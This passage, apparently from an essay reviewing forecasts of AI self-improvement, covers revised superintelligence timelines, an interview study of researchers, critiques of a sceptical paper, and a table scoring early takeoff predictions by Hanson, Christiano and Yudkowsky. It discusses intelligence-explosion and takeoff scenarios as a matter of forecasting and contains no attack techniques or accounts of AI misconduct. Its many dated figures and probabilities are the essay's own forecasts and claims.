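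Patel changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could arrive as early as 2027. His main reason was progress in mathematics, but he also cited AI companies' use of their own models. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. These figures don't measure how much more research they did.

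*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies to critics, one of whom used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel had described. Patel largely agreed about present models. He still considers GPT-6 narrow because it can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos. He claims AI that is good at AI research will make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

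Another critic objected that most of the work in building AI is turning vague aims into measures that a system can't cheat, and finding the data to go with them. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He had also helped with a study that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more. People who are experts only in machine learning can do that work, so an AI that does machine learning research might do it too. But the study covered public datasets, so it doesn't address Reed's point that the skills used in most jobs have left few records to filter.

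Others also shortened their forecasts. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, now thinks enormous changes may well come within months rather than years. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since the companies had been describing their own acceleration all along.

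The AI researcher Ege Erdil remains more doubtful. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a plan. Their timelines differ much more. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

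### What researchers and sceptics thought before the acceleration

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger), published in March 2026, reports interviews with 25 researchers. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI first helps with programming and then does more and more of the research itself. They disagreed about what would happen after that.

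Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Technical reasons to doubt explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews, and limits on computing power came up in eleven. Many researchers, both optimists and sceptics, expected choosing good ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. But only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement. One participant thought it was already happening bit by bit, and that people were wrong to imagine a single moment when someone would get it working.

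The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers had seen rapid progress firsthand and remembered earlier objections that had turned out to be wrong. But their firms gain from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such firms. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation.

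Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part. The interviews date from August and September 2025, more than a year before METR's study, so they can't show what the same people think now.

One sceptical argument from that period now looks weak. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi argued that there was no sign of an intelligence explosion sixty years after Good described one. The paper's first chart shows loss falling along an unbroken line from 2012 to 2025, which El Louadi took as evidence that AI was not improving itself.

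But he calculated that line instead of measuring it, using a 2020 formula to convert the growth in training compute into loss. A line calculated this way can bend only if the growth of compute changes, so it would have stayed straight even if AI had been inventing much better algorithms. The losses that OpenAI measured broke from their earlier trend in early 2026, but this doesn't prove the opposite conclusion, since the break may have causes other than AI.

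El Louadi's second chart shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Gains on such a test have to shrink as scores approach 100%, however fast the models are improving. He is more convincing when he points out that people came up with every major new design of the period and set the goals of every self-improvement experiment. Sceptics writing in 2026, such as Lambert and Naam, accept that AI is speeding up the research but argue that the self-improvement loop is too weak to cause runaway progress.

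### How the early predictions have fared

| Prediction | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Change comes from many inventions, not one | Hanson | Partly right, but general models have replaced many specialised systems |
| The first human-level AIs will be copies of human brains | Hanson | Very unlikely, since machine learning has advanced much faster |
| Fairly good AI comes before very good AI | Christiano | Right so far, including in AI research |
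| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano | Undecided, and in doubt if superintelligence comes soon |
| AI probably won't win Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano | Wrong |
| Smooth trends do not reveal when important abilities will appear | Yudkowsky | Largely right |
| The breakthrough will not be a larger GPT-3 | Yudkowsky | Undecided, though models of that family have gone very far |
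| One project leaves all the others behind | Yudkowsky | Not so far |

Interconnects describes two or perhaps three companies with access to the best models. This is far more concentrated than the economy-wide process Hanson imagined, but less concentrated than a single project with no rivals. The leading models still belong to the family that began with GPT. They needed new training methods, especially for reasoning, but these arrived one after another, and no single discovery separates the leading models from their predecessors.

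Christiano predicts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles within one year. This prediction could fail even if he is right about the technology. World output has been growing far too slowly to double in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first. The prediction could hold only if the economy took several more years to respond, for example because factories and robots are slow to build.

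Gradual progress can also be fast, though many people once took "gradual" to mean there would be plenty of time. METR's time horizons have doubled every few months without any large jump, and Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to about a quarter between February and August 2026. AI did some of the work before it could do most of it, as Christiano expected, but the change over those six months was very large. If the rest follows at that pace, a takeoff could be gradual throughout and still finish within a year or two.

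Yudkowsky and others who expected a sudden jump mostly placed it at the point where AI can improve itself without people. No system has reached that point, so smooth progress up to now is only weak evidence against a jump there. It is stronger evidence against a long period in which AI is almost useless for AI research, since AI already does a good deal of that research at Anthropic.
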